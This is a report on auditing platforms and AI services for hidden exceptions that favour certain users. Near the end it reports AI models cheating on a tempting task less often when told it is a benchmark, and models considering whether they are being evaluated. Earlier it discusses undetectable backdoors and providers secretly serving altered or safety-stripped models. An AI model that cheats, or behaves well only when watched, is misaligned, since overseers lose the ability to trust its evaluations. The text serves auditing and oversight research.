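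"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a classifier can have a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs won't find even one input on which the classifier differs from an honest version. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe and much of internet security relies on. It also assumes the tester has realistic computing power, because someone with unlimited time could try every input. For certain simple kinds of model, and under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems, the paper also proves that even a person with the weights and training data could not detect the backdoor.

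A calculation shows why more testing doesn't solve the problem. If each test has a probability *q* of activating an exception, then *n* independent tests will activate it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the exception, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of finding it. But if the exception requires a secret code of 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes. Testing a billion codes a second for the age of the universe would give about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the right one.

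The theorem concerns classifiers, so it doesn't establish how easily someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model, and it doesn't show that any company has hidden one. Some exceptions can still be detected. If a model favours anyone who claims to be a senator, an auditor can find out by making that claim. A black-box audit can therefore provide good evidence that the kinds of users the auditor imitates get equal treatment, but it can't rule out that someone has a secret way around the rules.

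However, a privileged user has to send a secret code to benefit from it. If the operator keeps complete records, they will contain the message with the code and the model's reply. An auditor with access to these records could notice the model doing something the stated policy forbids, without having to guess the code. This method would fail if the exception also switched off logging, as the flag on Anthropic's contractor accounts did.

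## Testing from outside with copied posts, paired accounts and samples

An outsider without access to an operator's records can still compare what happens when different people post the same thing. At the end of May 2020, an anonymous Twitter user opened the account @SuspendThePres and began copying Donald Trump's tweets word for word. According to VICE News, the user wanted to see whether Twitter would suspend an ordinary person for "the exact same language".

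Twitter took 68 hours to lock an account that copied Trump's tweets, LBC (2020) reported. The account had repeated his warning that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter locked it for 12 hours and made its owner delete the tweet, but left Trump's original up behind a notice that it had broken the rule against glorifying violence. In an interview for Mozilla's *Misinfo Monday*, the owner described three more suspensions, one for abuse and harassment and two for misleading information about voting. Trump's own tweets got only warning labels.

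Twitter replied that it had "temporarily locked out" the user, and that its different treatment of world leaders had been public since the previous summer. In June 2019, Twitter had announced that it might leave up rule-breaking tweets in the public interest, but would put them behind a notice and not recommend them. Fortune (2019) reported that the policy applied only to verified accounts of officials and candidates with more than 100,000 followers. The experiment demonstrated an exception that Twitter had already disclosed.

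X's current rule is vaguer. It requires a "high profile account" but gives no number of followers, so a mayor can't tell whether she qualifies. X also says exceptions for posts that glorify violence are unlikely.

Because the posts were identical, their wording couldn't explain why the two accounts were treated differently, but the accounts also differed in age, audience and history. After the first lock, the copying account had a violation on its record, so its later suspensions were not independent tests. The experiment also couldn't show whether Twitter had recorded a violation against Trump.

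A single copied post is also weak evidence of favouritism, because Twitter was inconsistent even when it had no obvious reason to be. *LAMBRETTA* (2022) examined the warning labels Twitter put on false claims about the 2020 American election. It found 17,241 pairs of nearly identical tweets in which Twitter had labelled at least one, but Twitter had labelled both in only 3,857 (22%). Someone who picked a labelled tweet at random from these pairs would have found its near-copy unlabelled about 63% of the time.

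### Accounts that researchers create

A paired test can overcome this noise by repeating the comparison many times, keeping everything but the user's identity as similar as possible. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025) notes that social scientists developed such audits to expose discrimination in housing and lending. The analyst counts only the pairs in which the platform removes one post and leaves the other up, because the rest provide no evidence of favouritism. If identity made no difference, each user's post should stay up equally often in these pairs, and in ten of them the prominent user's post would be the one left up nine or more times only about 1% of the time.

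Researchers often create the accounts themselves. For *Private Online Spaces Pose Serious Content Moderation Challenges*, staff of the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, opened hidden groups on Facebook, Discord and Roblox. They posted ten hateful items from one account and reported them from another. Discord removed nothing until the reports began. Facebook removed one image without a report and most of the other posts after reports, the first within three minutes. Roblox obscured the text of four posts and removed none.

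In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments to their own closed channels on Twitch, a live-streaming platform, to test its AutoMod filter. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to messages it had missed, it caught all of those messages.

Such tests can show how a system treats an ordinary new user. They can't reveal a list of privileged users, because new test accounts are never on it, no matter how many a tester creates. They can detect only privileges that a tester can buy or claim, such as the protection on the advertising accounts that Horwitz rented.

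Comparing a new account with a famous one can also exaggerate favouritism, because platforms may be unusually strict with new accounts. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that moderators and their bots were more likely to remove posts from temporary accounts. A researcher then read 48 removed items from these accounts and 48 items from each of three comparison groups. Every removed item broke a rule and every surviving one was acceptable, so the study concluded that Reddit treated temporary accounts the same as others.

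That conclusion is stronger than the sample allows. Finding no mistakes in 48 items is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Most surviving posts on any platform break no rule, so a small sample of them is unlikely to contain the violations that a lenient moderator let through. A better design would add a third group of established accounts with few followers, to separate the disadvantage of being new from the advantage of being famous.

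Test accounts are more useful as viewers, since they can then observe how the platform treats people who might be on a list. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used 120 of them on X during the 2024 American election. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, it found that right-leaning accounts gained most from being recommended to people who didn't follow them. But viewers can measure only reach and visible removals, not strikes.

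### Matching real users

Researchers can start with real prominent users, rather than invented ones, and look for ordinary users who posted the same material. *LAMBRETTA* shows how to do this at scale. Its software compared pairs of tweets by dividing the number of distinct words they shared by the total number of distinct words across the two. It treated tweets as near-copies if the result was between 0.75 and 0.9.

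The researchers also found that the accounts that posted labelled tweets were newer and had fewer followers than those that posted unlabelled ones. Favouritism would produce this difference, but a uniform rule could too if popular accounts disputed false claims more often. Twitter labelled about 20% of tweets that amplified a false claim and only 3% of those that disputed it, and the researchers did not separate these two groups when they compared labelled with unlabelled tweets.

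The 13,384 pairs in which Twitter labelled only one tweet would allow a better test. An analyst could check how often the labelled tweet came from the account with fewer followers. If Twitter treated larger and smaller accounts alike, this should happen about half the time, after adjusting for other differences between the accounts. The analyst would also have to allow for the same tweet appearing in many pairs, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

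Researchers also need to collect posts before the platform removes them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what the companies' research interfaces returned months later. By then, some posts were unavailable because of deletion, moderation or changes in account visibility. A researcher who relied only on the later data could miss the posts that showed unequal enforcement.

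Users can donate their own records, including penalties and appeals that nobody else can see. Donations from ordinary users could establish the normal penalty for a violation. In the Neymar case, they might have shown that his penalty was unusually light. However, people who benefit from an exception have little reason to volunteer their records. They may have no record to donate if the platform never told them about a violation.

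Detecting delayed enforcement requires repeated checks. One study in Rogers' book logged new Pornhub videos on upload and again after an hour, a day, a week and a month. This schedule would reveal a difference if a platform removed posts by ordinary users within hours and posts by listed users after five days. It couldn't distinguish a two-day delay from a six-day one, because both fall between the one-day and one-week checks. Another study in the book checked posts on X daily for a month, which is often enough to distinguish those delays.

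Outsiders usually don't know when software flagged a post, so they can't tell how long it waited for a decision. They can instead report both posts in a matched pair at the same moment and time the response. By chance, the prominent user's post would stay up longer in all eight of eight pairs only once in 256 attempts. Researchers must also check whether the user deleted the post. Platforms sometimes leave different messages for deletions and removals, but the wording can be ambiguous.

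### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share *p* of accounts is on a hidden list. A random sample of *n* accounts misses every one of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 0.3% of accounts are listed, which is only an assumption, the sample has to include about 1,000 accounts. But a listed account is useful for this test only if it has a flagged post. If one in 100 accounts has a flagged post during the study, and the rate is the same for listed accounts, *p* falls to 0.00003 and the sample has to include about 100,000 accounts. On average, three of those would be useful, and the auditor wouldn't know which.

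The overall removal rate wouldn't reveal an exception for listed users. If the platform removed 90% of ordinary users' violating posts and 50% of listed users', a random sample would show a rate of 89.9%, which nobody could distinguish from 90%.

Once the auditor knows who is listed, the test becomes easy. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two removal rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of posts needed in each group is approximately

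*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 90% and 50%, this gives 17 cases per group, and a slightly more careful version gives 20. A typical result would be 18 removals out of 20 for ordinary users and 10 out of 20 for listed ones. An auditor can use fewer cases if the effect is total. In the phone tests by Narayanan and Lee, all ten attempts at each of the three largest mobile carriers succeeded. If the true success rate at a carrier had been 50%, the chance of ten successes in a row there would have been about 1 in 1,000.

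Finding the listed accounts is the hard part. An auditor can choose prominent people, but some won't be on the list, and the platform will treat them like anyone else. The table uses the same removal rates, 90% and 50%, with the more careful calculation.

| Share of the prominent sample that is listed | Removal rate in that sample | Posts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 20 |
| Half | 70% | 62 |
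| A quarter | 80% | 199 |
| One in ten | 86% | About 1,000 |

Testers save more work by choosing people who are likely to be enrolled as privileged users than by collecting more posts from people who aren't. On Meta's platforms, government officials would be a better choice than journalists, whom Meta enrolled less systematically.

*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) formalizes this kind of test for the feeds that platforms show users. The auditor sets a small acceptable difference, ε₁, and a larger unacceptable one, ε₂. The test must correctly determine, with a chosen probability, whether the real difference is below ε₁ or above ε₂. The gap between ε₁ and ε₂ keeps the auditor from treating a trivial difference as a violation. The framework also gives the amount of data the test requires.

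The paper applies the framework to what earlier researchers called counterfactual regulations, which require similar feeds for users who are "identical except for one single property". Being on a privileged list could be that property. The paper also assumes that what a user sees next depends on what came before, so the auditor can monitor the platform over time. Some earlier methods treated each feed as independent, and a platform could pass by complying only during a test.

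The framework has drawbacks for detecting privileged users because it needs the platform to supply the data and it averages the difference over users. Suppose 0.3% of users get completely different treatment, which counts as a difference of 1, and everyone else gets identical treatment. The average difference is then 0.003, and the platform would pass if ε₁ were 0.01. Earlier methods focused on the user whom the platform could influence most, and a similar focus on the most favoured user would work better for detecting exceptions. Huleihel and Refael object that judging a platform by an extreme, hypothetical user can cause too many false alarms.

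### Were Twitter's shadow bans random errors?

Shadow banning means making a user or their posts less visible without telling them. Twitter denied doing it and in 2018 attributed some reported cases to bugs. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested whether random bugs could explain the pattern of shadow banning.

In April 2020, their software checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three restrictions: omitting a user from search suggestions, omitting them from search results altogether, and replacing their tweets with a message that they were unavailable. The researchers could observe each restriction directly, so they were unlikely to count an unrestricted user by mistake, but they could have missed restrictions they didn't know how to detect.

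The researchers started from four groups of accounts and followed interactions such as replies and retweets to find the accounts around them. Twitter had restricted 0.50% of the profiles around French members of parliament, 0.74% around celebrities, 1.97% around suspected bots and 2.34% around randomly chosen users. These rates mostly reflect the surrounding accounts, so they don't show that Twitter protected the politicians or celebrities themselves.

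If a bug struck users at random, each would have the same chance of a restriction, whoever their contacts were. The researchers set this chance at 2.34% and calculated the probability of the number of restricted users they saw in each neighbourhood around a random account. In one neighbourhood of 703 profiles, they would have expected about 16 restricted users but found about 319. The probability of this happening through a random bug was about 10⁻³¹⁵. A model in which restrictions could spread between contacts, like an infection, fitted the data much better.

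Le Merrer and colleagues therefore had good grounds to reject a random bug as the explanation, but their study did not identify what caused the clustered restrictions. A non-random bug, such as a spam filter that wrongly penalised people for replying to suspicious accounts, would also produce clusters, and so would a deliberate policy against groups that coordinate abuse.

The study calculated a separate probability for each of 947 neighbourhoods, which raises the problem of multiple testing. Even if restrictions were random, about 47 neighbourhoods could fall below the usual 5% significance level by chance. A simple correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.005%. The result still holds by a wide margin, because 14 neighbourhoods had probabilities below one in a billion.

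If researchers audited 200 celebrities and tested each one separately at the 5% level, they could expect to wrongly identify about ten as privileged even if none were. They should choose the people and outcomes before collecting the data, or use the first round only to find suspects and test those again with new posts.

### Other explanations for a difference

Groups can be penalised at different rates because they behave differently. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) followed 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had used a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second. But the first group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced panels of ordinary people rated the sites.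 The gap in suspensions is therefore not evidence of bias, although the study doesn't rule bias out.

Matching posts by their text removes much of this problem but doesn't control for context. Readers may take a president's post that shooting will follow looting as a threat backed by the power of the state, but see the same words as satire or protest when they come from an account that only copies his tweets. A platform that considers context could treat the two posts differently under a uniform rule, though the difference in context would more naturally justify a harsher penalty for the president.

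User reports also affect removals, as the test on Discord showed. Prominent people have larger audiences and probably get more reports, so their violating posts should come down sooner if the platform treats everyone alike. If those posts stay up longer, the extra reports can't explain it and the case for favouritism is stronger. It would be much harder to interpret a finding that prominent users lose more posts.

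Audience size can also affect enforcement legitimately, since a platform may give any widely seen post an extra review. To account for this, researchers could match a senator with a comedian who has as many followers, but the test will find no difference if both are on the exception list. It is safer to compare the senator with several groups of accounts that have different audience sizes, and to check whether treatment changes gradually with audience size or depends on who the person is.

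Both posts in a pair should also date from the same period. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports difficulty reproducing earlier findings, perhaps because TikTok had changed its recommendations and perhaps because the earlier studies were flawed. Methods that detect sudden changes, like the one researchers applied to Musk's view counts, can help identify when a platform changed its system. Comparing matched posts from the same week avoids much of the problem of such changes.

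### Legal and ethical limits

In 2021, the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main anti-hacking law, and in 2022 the Justice Department said it would avoid charging good-faith security research under it. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) argue in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that researchers have paid too little attention to a separate risk from anti-fraud laws. They had planned to test age-verification systems with disguises and various identity cards. They took care to avoid unauthorised access, but they would still have given the systems false information.

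Ordinary test accounts can involve similar deception. The Twitch researchers registered theirs with alias email addresses and a mix of personal and temporary phone numbers. A hostile company or government could use this to attack the research, even though it doesn't make the research fraud. Matching real users' public posts avoids false identities, but collecting those posts automatically may still break a platform's terms of service.

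European researchers may have more protection. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers break a platform's terms to study systemic risks. An auditor relying on the Act would have to argue that a hidden list contributes to such a risk. The ethics statement in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) makes a more general case for test accounts that serve the public interest, have no commercial purpose and collect only public content.

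Even lawful tests can harm people. A threat or slur posted as an experiment can upset whoever reads it, and a matched ordinary user who is reported as part of a test could lose their account. Tests can also burden staff. Narayanan and Lee's ethics board counted the mobile carriers' customer service workers as human subjects, although dozens of other boards had decided that "mystery shopper" studies didn't involve human subjects.

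Shukla and colleagues protected bystanders by using closed channels, but of the 43 large platforms they surveyed, only Reddit and Twitch met their requirements. Closed channels also have no public audience to see or report posts, so a test there can miss the parts of enforcement where a famous user might be treated differently.

Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' bots even though the bots kept to its messaging limits, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts. The researchers suspected that Twitch's anti-fraud systems caused the bans. A platform that can recognise test accounts well enough to ban them could also quietly treat them differently from other accounts.

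## Checking that auditors see the same system as users

Fairwashing is when an operator shows auditors a compliant system and users a different one. Auditors can miss it even if all their calculations are correct, because the operator may recognise their test accounts or clean up the data before handing it over.

### How two earlier deceptions came to light

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on for them. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One model emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although it had passed in the laboratory. Regulators investigated the discrepancy, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

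Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who might be trying to catch its drivers working illegally. It showed them a false version of the app, with cars that didn't exist. The *New York Times* exposed the tool in 2017 with the help of current and former employees.

Volkswagen's software responded to the test conditions, which the researchers could change by testing outside the laboratory. Uber's software instead responded to the person, so an inspector who tried again on another street would have seen the same false app. Comparing the inspector's screen with that of a stranger on the same corner might have revealed the difference.

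### When the operator supplies the data

Auditors often have to tell platforms about an audit in advance. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that this is regulators' current practice, so a platform could run a more lenient moderation model until the audit ended and then switch back.

An operator can also give auditors a flattering sample of its records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tried several ways of making a sample look fairer, then used statistical tests to check whether the altered sample still resembled the original data. The tests easily detected methods that changed individual people's characteristics. Subtler methods went undetected on three datasets. On another, cheating could go undetected when the sample was 10% of the original data, but not when it was 20%.

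An operator could easily hide a short list of privileged users from an auditor, because leaving out a few accounts in every 1,000 barely changes the overall figures. The auditor should therefore choose which accounts to examine rather than accept the operator's selection.

### Comparing the audit interface with a second source

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, considers a regulator that queries an official audit interface run by the platform. The regulator wants to know whether the system accepts women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men, a common rule of thumb in American employment law.

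Suppose the real system accepts 50% of men and 12% of women, a ratio of 0.24. The platform can pass by accepting 40% of women on the audit interface alone, which means reversing 28 of every 88 refusals, or 32%. In general, if the system accepts a share *m* of men and *w* of women, the platform has to reverse this share of the women's refusals:

(0.8*m* − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

More queries don't help the regulator, because every answer comes from the altered interface. (The paper's own formula for this threshold seems to have a sign error, since it gives a negative rate.)

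The proposed remedy is a second source that the platform doesn't control or can't easily falsify, such as the website that ordinary users see. The auditor pairs observations from the two sources and counts the mismatches. The auditor then judges separately whether the system is unfair and whether the platform manipulated the audit, so a platform could fail one test and pass the other.

The sources rarely match perfectly, even if the platform is honest. A hiring company's audit interface might have a field for gender while its public site accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. The study used a simple rule based on the name's last letter, which was right for 94.2% of the French names tested.

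Let *p* be the accuracy of the matching and *γ* the share of answers that the platform changed. An honest platform produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − *p*, and a cheating one at a rate of

*γp* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *p*)

With 127 comparisons and 94.2% accuracy, an auditor should find about seven mismatches on an honest platform, and the chance of finding more than 12 is below 5%. If the platform had changed 32% of the answers, the auditor should find about 43 mismatches.

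Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using American census data with French first names added. Their "platform" was a simple model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, with a ratio of 0.24 between women and men. They report detecting the 32% manipulation 70% of the time, using 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries. By the formula above, detection should have been almost certain. The rate may be lower because the simulated platform changed answers only for women it had refused, so most comparisons involved unaltered answers.

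They also report 100% detection with about 340 comparisons, but describe the same setting as using 90% of the budget, which would be 675 comparisons. At that setting, the margin of error on the fairness ratio was 57 percentage points, more than the gap between 0.24 and the legal threshold. The auditor would know that the platform had cheated but very little about how fairly it treated women. These exact numbers aren't reliable enough to plan a real audit around, but the idea of checking one source against another doesn't depend on them.

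The method also assumes that the platform doesn't falsify the public site for auditors, but Uber did this with its app. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their IP addresses and imitate ordinary users, which makes them harder to recognise, though not impossible. Records donated by real users would be harder to falsify, because the platform would have had to deceive those users before it knew they would take part.

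Checking a platform's data against a second source could reveal privileged-user exceptions as well as unfair averages. If a platform told a regulator that it had hidden a senator's post, anyone could check whether the post was still visible. Strikes aren't public, so there may be no second source for them.

### When the platform influences the calibration

The test works only if the auditor knows how many mismatches to expect from an honest platform. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the platform can influence the auditor's estimate of that number, it can make its manipulation undetectable.

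In the example with 127 comparisons, the platform could tell the auditor that names predict gender correctly only 66% of the time. The auditor would then expect about 43 mismatches, find about that many and conclude that nothing was wrong. The test would flag the cheating platform only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it wrongly flags honest ones, and collecting more data wouldn't help. Auditors should therefore use outside sources, such as a national census, to estimate how often names predict gender correctly.

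Platforms routinely give explanations of this kind, and many are true. TikTok warns researchers in its documentation that view counts in its research data can lag behind the live counts by up to ten days. An auditor who accepts this without checking might excuse a gap that has another cause. The auditor can check the explanation, because a gap caused by lag should close as a video gets older and shouldn't be larger for some politicians than for others with similar audiences.

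### Gaps in TikTok's and Meta's research data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite TikTok as evidence that the danger is real. From April 2024, Darius and his colleagues collected posts by about 400 European political parties ahead of that year's European Parliament elections. *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) reports that TikTok's research interface gave nearly correct like counts but far lower view and share counts than the app and website. The interface also combined comments with saves in one number and stopped collecting an account's followers after about 3,000.

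The team noticed the problem only because some numbers looked odd when they checked them by hand. They then used software to collect the public figures and compared them systematically with the interface's figures. After the team reported the problem, TikTok promised to fix it, and by July the differences in a random sample were marginal. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) dates the apparent fix to September and adds that the interface had failed to return some videos that were still public.

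Darius treated this as a fault and suggested that the interface was using an outdated or incorrect database. That seems more likely than fairwashing, since he reports nothing to indicate that the errors made TikTok look more compliant. The case is good evidence that a second source can expose bad data, but it does little to show that platforms deceive auditors. It also counts against Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' claim that any discrepancy between a social network's research interface and its website would immediately signal intentional manipulation.

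Missing data is a bigger obstacle to detecting exceptions than wrong numbers. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* found that researchers could retrieve about 75% of the posts that a test account had seen on TikTok and 50% of those on Instagram. For those posts, they got 17% of the data fields that TikTok had sent to the user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram had sent. The missing fields included ones that appeared to record warnings, fact-checks and reduced distribution. An auditor would need these fields to compare how a platform treats two accounts.

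For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the Instagram posts the test account saw. Researchers could therefore have compared celebrities with each other but not with most ordinary users. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later.

Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. Suppose an ordinary user and a senator post the same threat, and the platform removes only the ordinary user's. The researcher would have to delete their copy of the removed post, losing half of the evidence that the platform treated the two users differently. Even a record that the post once existed wouldn't prove that the platform had removed it, because the companies don't say why a post has become unavailable.

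### Whether an AI service gives everyone the same model

With a language model, an auditor can compare the replies directly. Companies that sell access to a model sometimes change it without telling customers, for instance by compressing its weights to save money. Because replies vary by chance, the auditor must compare two sets statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. It takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and measures agreement as the share of positions at which both have the same character or word fragment. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

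agreement within set A + agreement within set B − 2 × agreement between A and B

If pairs within each set agree at 20% of positions but pairs across the sets agree at only 17%, the result is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.34 = 0.06. Two sets from the same model should give a result close to zero. The auditor can estimate how much the result varies by chance by shuffling the replies between the sets many times and recalculating it after each shuffle.

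With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, because a setup error can also cause one.

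A dishonest provider might notice an auditor sending the same prompt ten times. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that providers could detect test questions and answer them with the model they advertise, or randomly mix replies from two models to make the test results less clear.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, made this harder by sending each of 100 ordinary-looking prompts only once. For every prompt, they also generated 100 replies from their own copy of the model. They scored each reply by how unexpected its words were to that copy, then worked out where the provider's reply ranked among the 100. If both models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures any departure from this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

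*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*ᵢ is the *i*th smallest rank. The value is large when a provider's replies are consistently too predictable or too surprising.

The table compares the two tests, each with 100 queries to the provider. Each score is a test's detection rate averaged over every share of requests that the provider might secretly send to the altered model, from none to all.

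| Hidden change | Zhu and colleagues' test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions that remove safety limits | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Heavy compression (4-bit) | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Light compression (8-bit) | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

The first row matters most here, because hidden instructions are one way to give a favoured customer a more permissive model. Both tests detected them well but mostly missed light compression. The earlier test can also raise a false alarm over a trivial difference. It flagged one provider every time because the replies lacked a leading space, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored it.

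Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. The method also requires a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude. Gao and colleagues' test needs only the model's replies, so an auditor could collect one set through an ordinary account and another through a favoured customer's account, then check whether both sets came from the same model.

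If auditors can't test through the favoured customer's account, a passed check is weak evidence that there are no exceptions, however many prompts they send. The choice of prompts matters too. Gao and colleagues found that extra training on computer code detectably changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles, so a specially trained model might be noticeable on almost any prompt. But if the provider has only switched off a safety filter for some customers, the difference will appear only in requests that the filter would have blocked.

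*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on "shadow" services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the replies it sampled. Hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what software it is running, could cover requests outside the sample but needs the provider's cooperation.

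### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when tested, even if its provider gives everyone the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties making AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

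A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a case where behaviour did change. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. This fell to 7% when the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With the same line, Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

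A model that picks up signs of a test might refuse an auditor posing as a senator but help a real senator. Auditors can partly check for this by running the same requests with and without a line identifying them as a test. If the line changes the replies, the model's good behaviour under audit is a poor guide to what users get. If the replies stay the same, the model may still have treated both versions as tests, so it would be better to run the comparison on requests taken from real users' conversations.

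## What regulators can inspect under European and British law

Regulators can order a platform to hand over its exception lists, whereas outside testers have to guess who is on them. The main European law is the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, which has about 264 million. The European Commission supervises these services together with national regulators.

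### Whether the DSA forbids hidden exceptions

Article 14 requires platforms to publish the restrictions they place on users' content, along with the policies, procedures and tools they use to moderate it. Platforms must apply these restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for the rights of everyone involved.

A secret list that determines whose posts stay up is hard to reconcile with Article 14's duty to publish. Meta could answer that it describes cross-check on its website, and that the article doesn't mention names or entry thresholds. That defence wouldn't cover an exception Meta had never disclosed, such as the strike limits it reportedly set for high-value advertisers.

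The duty to be objective is less clear, because the article doesn't explicitly require equal treatment. Extra review for a war reporter could count as diligent, and it protects the reporter's freedom of expression. But an advertiser's spending doesn't affect whether a post breaks a rule, so a list based on revenue is much harder to call objective. To make this argument, the Commission would need to know why Meta had listed each account.

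### What the public records leave out

A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must give the user a statement of reasons and send it, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) counted more than 32 million such decisions by Instagram in May 2025 and compared them with the company's other disclosures.

The database covers only restrictions, so a post that an allowlist protects never appears in it. Each entry gives the dates of the post and the restriction, which makes delayed enforcement visible. But the entries don't identify accounts, and a senator's post that waited five days for review would look the same as a post that nobody noticed for five days. The database also doesn't show when a privileged user receives a lighter penalty than others would. If it had existed in 2019, it would have recorded the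 removal of Neymar's posts but not Meta's decision to spare his account.

Platforms also publish enforcement totals. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, when Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. It doesn't mention cross-check or compare enforcement between types of account. Its median response times also wouldn't reveal most delays. Meta took a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' notices of illegal content, and that figure would barely change if one notice in 100 concerned a listed account and took five days.

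Breakdowns are more informative than combined figures. Meta reports an overturn rate of 4.1% for automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram together, but the rate for Facebook content is higher in each of the EU's 24 official languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate is probably lower because it also counts the roughly 105 million Facebook accounts that software closed. Meta could publish a similar breakdown for listed and unlisted accounts without naming anyone.

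People who report a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up. Facebook users made 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary content, and Meta removed something in about 10% of cases. Users who appealed the removal of their own content succeeded about 35% of the time. Many reports are unfounded, so this gap isn't evidence of favouritism. An outsider who reports a senator's post can use the right to complain to make Meta decide a second time, and can keep a dated record of both decisions.

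### What the annual audits tested

Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. An auditor checking compliance with Article 14 could therefore ask for the cross-check lists and compare how Meta treats listed and unlisted users.

Whether an auditor would find a violation depends on the standard. The Commission's audit rules on EUR-Lex define the auditor as an organisation that the platform has contracted. The platform also supplies benchmarks for judging its own compliance, and the auditor can comment on them, according to the copy on Eurlexa. If Meta's benchmark for objective enforcement were that reviewers had followed internal procedures, cross-check could pass, because it is an internal procedure.

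Nineteen companies published their first audits at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The accounting firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2024) announced that more than 90% of the conclusions showed full compliance and that none was "adverse".

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok on three subjects: users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data. The auditors followed a general assurance standard from financial auditing. Its methods include inspecting records, watching staff work, interviewing managers, getting confirmation from third parties, and independently repeating the company's own control procedures (reperformance).

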